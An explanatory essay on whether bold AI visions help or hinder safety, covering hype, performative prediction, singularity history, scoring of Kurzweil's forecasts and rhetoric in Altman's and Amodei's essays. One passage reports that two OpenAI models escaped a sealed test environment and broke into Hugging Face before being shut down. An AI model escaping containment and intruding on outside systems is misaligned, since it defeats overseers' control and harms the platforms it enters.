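# Whether bold long-range technological visions help or hinder safe AI development

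## What long-range technological visions are and how they can affect AI safety

A long-range technological vision is a public account of what a technology will make possible, usually a decade or more ahead, intended to move people as well as inform them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has attracted such visions since its early decades. Some promise material abundance and the end of most diseases, while others warn of human extinction. Most depend on either artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, or superintelligence, a system that far exceeds people at nearly all of it. Neither existed when the visions began. The people who build AI grew up with these visions and now write their own, as do many of the people who work on AI safety, which includes the research, company practice and public rules meant to prevent AI from causing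 serious harm. Their gravest concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

People disagree about whether these visions have made safety work easier or harder. Critics accuse the visionaries of hubris, arguing that nobody can know what a technology will do decades from now and that people who claim to know gain money and authority by doing so. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promoters of AGI attract immediate investment and political attention with promises set too far in the future for anyone to check. Defenders reply that governments and companies don't plan far ahead, and that a vivid account of a distant danger gets them to prepare for something that would otherwise take them by surprise.

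### Visions, forecasts, scenarios and hype

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of about ten thousand words. According to Barkett's summary in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), Amodei imagined the defeat of most diseases, a doubling of the human lifespan and a permanent victory of liberal democracy over authoritarian rule. He announced no product and disclosed no technical finding. The essay is a vision in the full sense because Amodei describes a future and also asks readers to want it.

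A forecast is a claim about the future that is specific enough to score later, with a date, a probability or both. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made two in June 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted him as expecting that 2026 would likely bring systems able to "figure out novel insights" and that 2027 "may" bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. The dates make these statements forecasts, but they are rough ones, because Altman did not say which insights would count as novel and no outcome could refute a claim that robots "may" arrive. AI researchers use "timeline" to mean a person's estimate of when a given AI capability will arrive.

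A scenario is a detailed story of one way events could go, not necessarily the most likely one. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote a set of scenarios about advanced AI for policymakers who face conflicting reports of what AI can do. According to GESDA's *Scenarios and foresight*, such exercises are meant to disrupt planners' conventional thinking so that they consider novel and extreme possibilities. A scenario may therefore serve its purpose even if it never happens, whereas giving a 95% chance to an event that never happens counts against a forecaster.

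Hype is promotion that claims more for a technology than the evidence supports. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives the example of employers who boast of cutting staff with the help of AI and then quietly hire people again. The rehiring soon exposes this kind of hype. Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for promises of civilisational change with no date by which they could fail. Accusations of deep hype are harder to prove. Someone who promises abundance at an unspecified time has offered too little evidence, but nobody can yet show that the promise was false. A single text can also fit several of these categories. Altman's June 2025 essay, for example, was a vision that included forecasts, and some of its first readers called it shameless hype.

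### How a prediction can change what happens

Unlike a weather forecast, a prediction about technology can influence what it predicts, because the people who hear it include those who will build, fund or regulate the technology. Sociologists of expectations study this influence, and Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced a body of their work in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. As Barkett explains, the central idea is that promising a technology helps to create the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, add that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when investors have to keep funding it although nobody has yet demonstrated its practical value.

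Harro van Lente, one of Borup's co-authors, described the process as a cycle. Someone makes a broad promise, and funders and users turn it into specific requirements. They check progress against those requirements, and the promoters then strengthen, qualify or drop the promise. Recent AI investment shows the early part of the cycle. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue AI that improves itself, and that the researcher Lilian Weng left a company she had co-founded to lead work on the same goal at OpenAI. Both cases also reflected existing progress, not just expectations, since investors could see that AI systems had already begun to do some research.

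*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines performative prediction as prediction that can change the thing being predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928 he argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause activity that altered the outcome, so economists could not forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone. This effect can make a prediction more or less accurate. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers switch to that road and fill it.

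In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found an answer to Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which has no influence on events, from a public one, which may. Write ŷ for the public prediction and R(ŷ) for the outcome once people have reacted to it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The prediction comes true if

ŷ = R(ŷ).

If R is continuous, meaning its value never jumps, at least one such ŷ must exist. A line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge without lifting the pencil has to touch the diagonal.

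An example with invented numbers shows how a warning about AI can change the risk it predicts. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 30% if nobody takes a warning seriously, and more alarming warnings prompt more precautions, so that publishing a forecast of ŷ changes the chance to R(ŷ) = 0.30 − 0.20ŷ. If an expert publishes a forecast of 30%, the precautions lower the chance to 24%, so the forecast is too gloomy. A forecast of 25% would come true. But if the expert announces certain disaster, the chance falls to 10%, the lowest possible in this example, even though that forecast is the least accurate. The example leaves out how people would treat that expert's next warning. It shows that a warning's accuracy and its benefit need to be checked separately. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that predictions that shape outcomes can always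 meet strict standards of validity but are not always desirable.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who brought this problem into machine learning in 2020, call a model "performatively stable" when it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because nothing the model's user observes will count against it, even if another model would have done better. A belief about AI could become stable in the same way. If investors and engineers act on the expectation that AGI is near, the resulting progress will seem to confirm it, but they won't learn where a different expectation would have led. Unlike a platform, which can try another model next month, they can't rerun history to find out.

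Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared, institutionally backed picture of a desirable future reached through technology. They developed the idea by comparing nations. Barkett applies it to OpenAI and Anthropic, arguing that a chief executive's essay to humanity can determine the terms in which people imagine the future, much as a state's policy document can. Barkett bases this argument on a close reading of one essay by Altman and one by Amodei, and concedes that this method cannot establish whether the essays persuaded anyone.

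### From Good's machine to Altman's "singularity"

Most later versions of the "intelligence explosion" idea go back to a passage that the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

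*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) popularised the term "singularity" for the point at which intelligence greater than human drives progress and our existing models of the world stop working. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also gave reasons why it might never come. For example, if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware progress could level off before any machine "woke up". But if the singularity was possible, he thought nobody could prevent it, because every advance in automation confers such an advantage that a country that banned it would only leave that advantage to others. He thought people could still set the initial conditions, though he admitted that, as with starting an avalanche,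 the right nudge might not be clear.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which several founders of AI companies read closely. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) places Bostrom in a line of thinkers from Good through Vinge and Kurzweil, and among the writers who regard AGI as an unavoidable milestone that could end in catastrophe.

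Before 2024 the best-known visionaries were mostly academics and authors, but from then on they were increasingly the people selling the technology. Altman published *The Intelligence Age* on 23 September 2024, writing that humanity stood at "the doorstep of the next leap in prosperity", and Amodei's essay followed within weeks. In June 2025, Altman argued in "The Gentle Singularity" that the change would be gradual and that each new capability would soon feel routine. By the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, had said the world was in the "foothills of the singularity", while Amodei preferred the phrase "the AI exponential". Altman went furthest, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" on the *Relentless* podcast of 25 July 2026.

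He spoke days after OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Several experts denied that this or any other event amounted to a singularity. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, point out that a language model's internal parameters do not change while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. This is true but a weak objection to Good, whose machine designs a successor and need not alter itself. A stronger argument against a singularity is that people still choose the research goals and check the results, as Axios also reported. Another, which the analyst Brian Jackson made in an interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez, is that the models were pursuing a task that humans had assigned and OpenAI was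 able to shut them down.

Altman's claim is hard to test. Vinge described a break that would throw out all the previous rules, perhaps in the blink of an eye. In Altman's gradual version, daily life goes on as before, and, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, people could treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. A statement like that functions as a vision even though it is worded as a report.

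### The premise that hope and fear share

Good's paper expresses both hope and fear. The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, but the paper's famous passage makes everything depend on the machine's docility. Vinge imagined a universe full of "benevolent gods" and, in the next paragraph, wrote that the physical extinction of the human race was possible. Company leaders also move between hope and fear. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*, reported that Altman admitted "no one knows what happens next". A year later, according to Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, Altman said on a podcast that he expected the singularity to be "hugely positive", but he also called some other companies' visions "quite terrifying".

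The hopeful and fearful visions share the premise that AI will become enormously powerful, but differ on whether people will control that power and who will benefit. Oldenburg and Papyshev found this premise in two texts that otherwise have little in common. One is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity. The other is the 2023 manifesto of the investor Marc Andreessen, who believes that more technology can solve any material problem. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that both camps present AI's course as predetermined. This fits Andreessen better than the institute, which wants an international agreement to halt or strictly limit development and so must think that people can still stop it.

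The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity. In a passage reproduced by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they grant that its impact may be large but object that utopians and dystopians both treat it as something like a separate species. If they are right, both kinds of vision are misleading in the same way, and a government that prepares mainly for superintelligence will have prepared for the wrong thing. But a government that plans around their view will have done far too little if that view is wrong.

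### What counts as helping or hindering

A vision helps AI safety if it leads to more or better safety research, more careful companies, better rules, or attitudes that fit the evidence more closely, and hinders it if it leads to the opposite. By this standard, a vision hinders safety if it frightens people about an impossible danger or reassures them about a real one. Faster AI progress counts as a hindrance only where it leaves safety researchers less time or tempts companies to cut corners.

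A vision's effects should always be judged against what would have happened without it. The clearest comparison is with Grunberg and Modigliani's private prediction, in which the author holds the same belief about the future but tells nobody. When a graduate reads a book about superintelligence and joins a safety team, the book deserves full credit only if she would otherwise have done nothing useful for safety and nobody equally good would have taken the post. If the same book persuaded an investor to fund a company that then rushed out a dangerous system, the assessment should include that too.

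Researchers can't observe what would have happened without a particular vision, so they have to study its effects indirectly. They can show an account of the future to some people and withhold it from others. This isolates the effect of the words, but usually measures only opinions over a short time. They can also ask founders and officials what moved them, though hindsight colours the answers. Or they can look at what changed after a famous statement, but bold statements tend to appear when the technology itself is moving. For example, Altman declared the singularity on a podcast within days of the disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in. If officials grew more cautious that August, they may have been reacting to the podcast, but the break-in was a better reason for caution.

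## Whether technology can be foreseen decades ahead

Critics who call long-range predictions hubris claim that the people who make them are arrogant and that nobody can know the distant future. Arrogant people are sometimes right, so the first claim doesn't settle whether their predictions are sound. The second matters for safety because governments have to decide which predictions to prepare for. Critics support it by examining the reasoning behind long-range predictions. A more direct test is to count how many predictions came true among those whose dates have passed.

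### How much a believer has to prove

Some sceptics hold that nobody can make meaningful predictions about technology over several decades. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call them "strong" sceptics and count the philosopher Margaret Boden among them. They see a similar caution in the economist Daron Acemoglu, who declined to estimate AI's economic effects more than ten years ahead. "Weak" sceptics make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth than enthusiasts do. Fisher and Severini also divide believers in transformative AGI into strong and weak. Kurzweil is a strong believer because he regards the transformation as inevitable, whereas Bostrom is a weak one because he considers it only likely.

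Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute depends on questions that "may never be fully answerable", though they do not claim that prediction is impossible. In their view, anyone who thinks AGI is on the way carries a heavy burden of proof and must show that a machine can be intelligent and that people could recognise its intelligence, that the historical pattern of technological change will hold over the long term, and that technology will continue to advance exponentially. Knowing how today's AI systems work does not settle any of these points.

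They ask for too much on the last point. An exponential quantity grows by the same percentage every year, and nothing physical can do that forever. But AGI requires only enough growth to reach human ability, even if progress stops soon afterwards. Kurzweil, who extends his curve from the Big Bang to a universe saturated with intelligence, therefore has much more to prove than someone who extends a five-year trend by another three years.

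Even short extensions can go wrong, and a little mathematics shows why. Many technologies follow an S-curve, which means that they improve or spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling. The standard version is

dy/dt = r · y · (1 − y/K),

where y is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate far below the ceiling. When y has reached 5% of K, the technology is still growing at 95% of its original rate, which someone with imperfect data can't distinguish from exponential growth. At half of K the growth rate has halved and the bend is plain. A forecaster who wants to know the ceiling early has to find it somewhere other than in the curve.

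Kurzweil grants that each technology levels off, but argues that another then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so that computing as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used in *The Singularity Is Near*, thinks that this overall growth also follows an S-curve and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of the curve for an exponential. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil answered that they merely disagree about how long the levelling off will take, but that makes a large difference to predictions of when AGI will arrive. Fisher and Severini also cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, maintaining the same pace of discovery requires doubling research effort over each such period. AI could supply the extra effort if it can do research,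 but whether it can is part of what the two sides dispute.

In 1904 the historian Henry Adams inferred a "Law of Acceleration" from the repeated doubling of coal extraction, and he later extended it to human thought. He wrongly predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Confidence without support

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, asked how well academics support their claims about an AI catastrophe. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two academic databases, for papers on AI and existential risk. They found 233 records and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject. At least two of the three read each paper, noting how it defined AI, how it handled dates and probabilities, and what it said about the conditions that dangerous AI would require.

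They report "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". Many papers assumed that machines would become conscious or self-aware, although philosophers and neuroscientists have disputed this for decades. Calculated probabilities were very common. One paper gave a 5% chance of AGI arriving within the next few years, and another concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost none of the 81 papers discussed the chips, data centres, investment and politics on which any such future depends. One exception was by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that growth in AI would run into physical limits and falling research productivity.

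This is good evidence that confident writing about AI catastrophe often rests on weak arguments, but it is hard to say how often, because Bareis and colleagues describe tendencies and don't count the papers that made unsupported claims. They also left out books, blogs and preprints, where much of the debate takes place, as they acknowledge. More importantly, they judged how well claims were supported, and a badly supported claim can still be true. Their conclusion that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible trajectories goes further than their method allows, since they say that nobody can prove or disprove such futures.

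Critics also object that a numerical probability makes its author seem precise and authoritative. It often does, but it also lets readers check the author's accuracy. If someone publishes fifty dated predictions at 80%, about forty should come true. Readers can't check a single probability for an event in 2100 this way, because they would have to wait until then to see whether it happened.

### Kurzweil's marks

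Kurzweil's predictions are easier to check than those of most futurists because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in hundreds of separate statements. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own 147 predictions for 2009, calling 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that what he predicted was only a few years away, which he thought fair because he had made his predictions by the decade. This allowance is odd because he explains in the same essay that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing. By his own account, then, a few years can decide whether a forecast is useful.

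Kurzweil also had a stake in the result. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* noted that his ventures depended on the credibility of his vision, among them Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a score from people with less at stake. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from the online forum LessWrong and a futurology group on Reddit. Eighteen offered to help and nine did, producing 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a random order, so that nobody could choose the easy ones. Armstrong allowed the predictions until 2011 to come true and told the volunteers not to mark one down for being trivial. But he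 also told them to give no benefit of the doubt to ambiguous wording, and to ask whether someone in 1999 could have profited from believing the statement. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, scored the same list under nearly the same instructions.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers assessing 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding).

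| Who scored | What they scored | Right or nearly right | Wrong or nearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | the same list | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% | 67% |

The volunteers' figures are shares of assessments, so a statement that several people assessed counts several times. Armstrong checked whether the volunteers who made the most assessments had skewed the results for 2009, and found that weighting all nine volunteers equally made very little difference.

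### Why the scores differ so much

Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers in 2009 would not have keyboards, and he marks this prediction as true. He says that every portable computer had a keyboard in 1999, but that ten years later most were phones, music players, cameras and game consoles without keyboards. His original passage supports this reading, because it describes devices that make phone calls and give directions.

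Another scorer can mark the same prediction as false, because in 1999 "portable computer" meant a laptop, and laptops still have keyboards. The two scorers agree about every device on sale in 2009 and differ only over what Kurzweil predicted. Armstrong's profit test doesn't settle the disagreement, since a laptop maker who believed Kurzweil and dropped the keyboard would have lost a fortune, while a phone maker who read the whole passage might have profited greatly.

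With enough statements of this kind, a forecaster's record depends mostly on who scores it. Suppose a list of 100 predictions contains 30 that are clearly right, 30 that are clearly wrong and 40 like the one about keyboards. A generous scorer will report 70% and a strict one 30%, and neither will have made a mistake. Some of Kurzweil's statements were too vague to score at all. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* quoted one about employees' "learning and skill acquisition" and asked what Kurzweil was talking about.

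The score also depends on how a scorer divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who explained his marking under *Assessing Kurzweil* had scored the first half as false and the second as true, or one out of two. Someone who treated the sentence as a single prediction would have marked it false. Other statements all depend on computers getting faster, so the 172 statements amount to far fewer than 172 independent tests.

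The percentage of predictions that came true also doesn't measure how hard they were to make. One reader thought it obvious that China would become a powerful economic player, and another answered that its growth could have stalled, as Japan's had. Information theory can measure this difficulty, because an event to which people gave probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A correct prediction of something that contemporaries gave a 5% chance is worth 4.3 bits, while ten correct predictions of things they gave a 95% chance are worth only 0.7 bits together. A fair scheme would also penalize misses. But nobody collected such probabilities in 1999, so the scorers had no baseline. Armstrong said that even 30% was much better than chance and called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator" who was very poor at assessing himself. The claim about Kurzweil's self-assessment is much better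 supported than the claim about his predictions, since no one has worked out what percentage would have come true by chance.

### Other futurists

*Futurist predictions*, by the software engineer Dan Luu, was harsher. Luu took his futurists from a Wikipedia list to avoid choosing ones that suited his argument. He gave Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, had written too vaguely for him to score. His figure for Kurzweil doesn't contradict Armstrong's outright, because Luu used a different set of predictions, which an admirer had cited in support of Kurzweil's 86%.

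Luu attributes the weak forecasters' poor results to their habit of applying one or two big ideas to every subject and rarely studying their own mistakes. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would soon rise by more than a year every year. Luu points out that it was rising by about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and that a graph of life expectancy since 1950 shows no acceleration.

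The people who did well in Luu's review tended to know their subject in depth, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, whom he scored at 50%. But Luu chose these people from memory, which tends to favor forecasters who turned out to be right. He admits this, and says he gained confidence from reaching much the same conclusions as Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasting with quite different data. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions, which are excellent for winning bets but would not have warned anybody of a technological upheaval.

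Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, judged past forecasters more favourably in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022). He drew on work by Arb Research, a consultancy that scored the predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Whether a track record is good enough depends on how the predictions will be used. An investor who backs many companies can tolerate a forecaster who is wrong more often than right, but a regulator who must choose one rule for a whole industry needs a more reliable forecaster, or a rule that does little harm if the prediction fails.

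### Forecasts of AI itself

Most of these records concern technology in general. Forecasts of current AI systems are recent, so the results cover only a few years. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, graded its predictions for 2025 and found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace it had described. Like Kurzweil, the group graded its own predictions, but its result was unfavorable. At that rate, a milestone that the scenario places two years away would arrive after about three. This is a substantial error, but a safety team that had prepared for the faster pace would have gained a year rather than wasted its work.

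The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported an error in the other direction in 2026. Recent results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Benchmarks can overstate how useful a system is at work, so the experts may have been less wrong about AI's practical effects than about its test scores.

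These two results are evidence against the popular rule of thumb that people believe technologies are nearer than they are. Adding years to the median expert's forecast of AI would have made it worse. Whatley and Agar (2025) call this tendency "horizon bias" and give good examples, such as Elon Musk's target for his first mission to Mars, which has moved from 2022 to 2024, then to 2026 and 2028. The bias probably depends on who is forecasting, since Musk is selling something and most survey respondents are not.

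Surveys have their own weaknesses. Fisher and Severini note that most respondents to surveys Bostrom relied on came from conferences run by the survey's own creators, and that in one survey only 31% of those invited replied. They suspect that people who already believed in AGI were the most likely to answer. If so, the results probably err towards early dates. The later panel expected slower progress than occurred, which shows that expert forecasts are not always overexcited, but not that the older surveys were reliable.

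### Sceptics can be scored too

Doubting a prediction usually means making another. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the growth of internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. In the United States it has since reached about 92% and is still rising. Modis had called his figure notional rather than scientific, though sceptics seldom accept that qualification from Kurzweil. His forecast was about twenty points too low even though internet use has a known ceiling of 100%, so S-curves are a poor guide to technologies whose ceiling nobody knows.

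*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) applies the same analysis to believers and doubters, with five cases that include Kurzweil's predictions and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that run to 2050. He began grading them once a year in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019).

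Few sceptics forecast with a probability and a date. The claim that "AGI is not coming any time soon" has the same fault as a forecast Whatley and Agar found in a consultancy's 2022 report, which said synthetic biology would make ageing treatable but not when. A sceptic who gave AGI a 10% chance by 2035 would take a risk comparable to the visionary's.

Strong sceptics may reply that they make no forecast because they think nobody can. This is consistent, but deep uncertainty is only a reason to distrust a precise date for AGI, not a reason to prefer a late one. If nobody can know when AGI will arrive, a government that does nothing for fifty years is acting as though it knew AGI was fifty years away.

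### Direction, speed and social consequences

People have been fairly good at foreseeing the direction of technology, at least in computing. In the 1980s Kurzweil predicted a worldwide network that would connect people to one another and to human knowledge. He also predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which happened in 1997. Some of his ideas about software looked more accurate as time passed. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* observed in 2020 that speech recognition and live translation had become practical only in the previous few years, and doubted that anyone could have predicted this in 1999 by extending the trends of the time. His expectations for hardware and biology were less accurate. Volunteers assessing his predictions for 2019 unanimously rejected five statements, including that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that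 artificial touch would be fully convincing. Direction is also the easiest thing to get right, because a prediction without a date can come true at any time.

It is harder to predict when a technology will arrive than what it will be. The thirteenth-century monk Roger Bacon foresaw self-propelled vehicles and flying machines but, as Whatley and Agar remark, expected them far too soon. The ultraintelligent machine that Good expected in the twentieth century did not appear. Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions scored lower than his ten-year ones, and Luu found that Kurzweil's predicted date for unlimited life expectancy had moved later by more than a year each year. In the short record of AI forecasting, some predicted dates were too early and others too late. This favours planning for a range of dates, including early ones, over adopting the most persuasive forecaster's date.

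Forecasts of social consequences have the worst record when they predict great change. Kurzweil predicted that computing would bring continued economic expansion by 2009, which The New Atlantis singled out for ridicule after the recession. He also expected that by 2019 most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would be remote. The volunteers marked these predictions as false. Within months the pandemic made them temporarily true, through technology that people had owned for years but had mostly preferred not to use this way. A forecast of what a machine can do doesn't cover whether people will want it, who will pay for it, or what other events that year will affect its use.

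Yet the two statements about 2019 that the volunteers rated most accurate were also social: that a human underclass would still exist, and that privacy would remain a major political issue despite strong encryption. Both predicted that an old problem would outlast new technology, at a time when many people hoped otherwise. Amodei's permanent victory for liberal democracy is the opposite sort of prediction, and little in these records supports confidence in it. Human extinction is harder to classify because it depends partly on whether engineers can control a very capable machine and partly on how companies and governments behave. Past forecasting records cannot settle in advance whether it will happen. They will also only ever show failed predictions of extinction, because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

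## Who has the authority to describe everyone's future

Even a forecaster with a perfect record would have no right to decide what everyone else should want. An engineer may correctly predict that a new dam will flood a valley, but that does not entitle her to decide whether the region should build it. Critics who accuse AI's visionaries of hubris often make a similar objection, that a few unelected company leaders describe everyone's future in terms that make their own work seem necessary.

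The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in *Prophecy* (2026) that predictions are exercises of power. This is easiest to see when the prediction is about an individual. A bank that predicts an applicant won't repay a loan turns her down, so she never gets the chance to prove it wrong. Predictions about AGI work less directly, because they have power only if other people act on them. Barkett notes that the same claim carries weight coming from the head of an AI company and none coming from an anonymous blogger. Véliz's claim therefore fits predictions by people who have an audience or the means to carry them out. JSTOR Daily's *The First Futurists and the World They Built* describes a long line of such people, from the utopian socialist Henri de Saint-Simon to today's technology executives. They offered a vision, said it was inevitable, and in some cases had the resources to bring it about.

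### Two essays by chief executives

Barkett compared Altman's "The Intelligence Age", which is about a thousand words long, with Amodei's much longer *Machines of Loving Grace*. In both essays, Barkett found four "rhetorical operations", or ways of wording a text that lead readers to accept the author's authority without an argument for it. The essays support some of these findings better than others.

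In the "self-exemption move", an author rejects the role of prophet and then takes it on. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, writes that he dislikes hearing AI leaders talk as if it were their mission to bring about the future "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts the defeat of most diseases. Barkett distinguishes this from ordinary caution by asking whether the disclaimer narrows the claims that follow, and concludes that it doesn't. But Amodei is surer that AI will transform biology than that it will reduce poverty, and he sees "no strong reason" to think it will favour democracy. Barkett's example from Altman is weaker. When Altman admits that AI will not be "an entirely positive story", he is conceding that it has risks, not disclaiming any authority, so Barkett has found the move in only one of the two essays.

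Barkett uses the term "teleological naturalization" for presenting the results of particular people's decisions as the destination of history. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and puts the Intelligence Age next. He writes that humanity has learned to "melt sand" and turn it into chips that run AI, and that this may be the most consequential "fact" in history. Barkett points out that Altman could have called it a decision or an investment. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman called AGI "just another tool in this ever-taller scaffolding of human progress".

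Barkett also objects to Altman's three-word history of AI, "deep learning worked", because it leaves out the people who chose to fund the research. But Altman does mention a choice in the next sentence, which the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes, when he adds that "we dedicated increasing resources to it". In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) warns that without enough infrastructure, AI will become mostly a tool for rich people. The choices he presents are still narrow, because he leaves open how much infrastructure to build but not whether to build it.

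Barkett goes too far in finding the same inevitability in Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991", which refers to the end of the Cold War and to a world in which democracies keep the upper hand. Amodei says that outcome depends on a coalition of democracies gaining a lead in AI and making "extraordinarily wise decisions", and he warns that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He does write, however, that the basic development of the technology itself "seems inevitable" unless the risks derail everything.

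"Qualified acknowledgment" means admitting a risk and then carrying on as if it made little difference. Altman's treatment of jobs is a clear case. He has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and he says a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. Neither point explains how workers who lose their jobs to AI would share in the new wealth.

The charge fits Amodei less well. He lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of physical experiments and the shortage of data. Barkett thinks the list mainly serves to make Amodei's optimistic figures look calculated, but the limits do affect those figures. Amodei guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, yet "very skeptical" of 100 years in one. Both are at least a hundred times the normal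 rate, but the one-year version is harder because experiments take a minimum time, however many run in parallel. Barkett is right that the figures rest on guesses, as Amodei says.

The last operation, "implicit indispensability", makes a company seem necessary to the future without presenting it as a business. One way to do this is to use "we" for humanity in one sentence and for the company in another. Altman's remark about resources is a good example, because the "we" who dedicated them were mostly companies and their investors. Barkett's account of Amodei is less accurate. Barkett counts two mentions of Anthropic where there are four, and says that neither author mentions the commercial dynamics of AGI, although Amodei attributes AI's development to "powerful market forces". Amodei also explicitly makes companies like his own indispensable, saying that his plan for the democracies would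 require "close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments".

Barkett argues that two rival companies with different cultures would not have arrived at the same pattern by chance, so it must partly reflect the position they share. Barkett concedes that imitation may explain some of the similarity and that there is no comparable company to contrast them with. Vinge's older vision does offer a contrast, because he had no AI company and still thought that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible. Claims of inevitability are therefore older than the companies, whose leaders may have picked up the idea from books but, unlike Vinge, can act on it.

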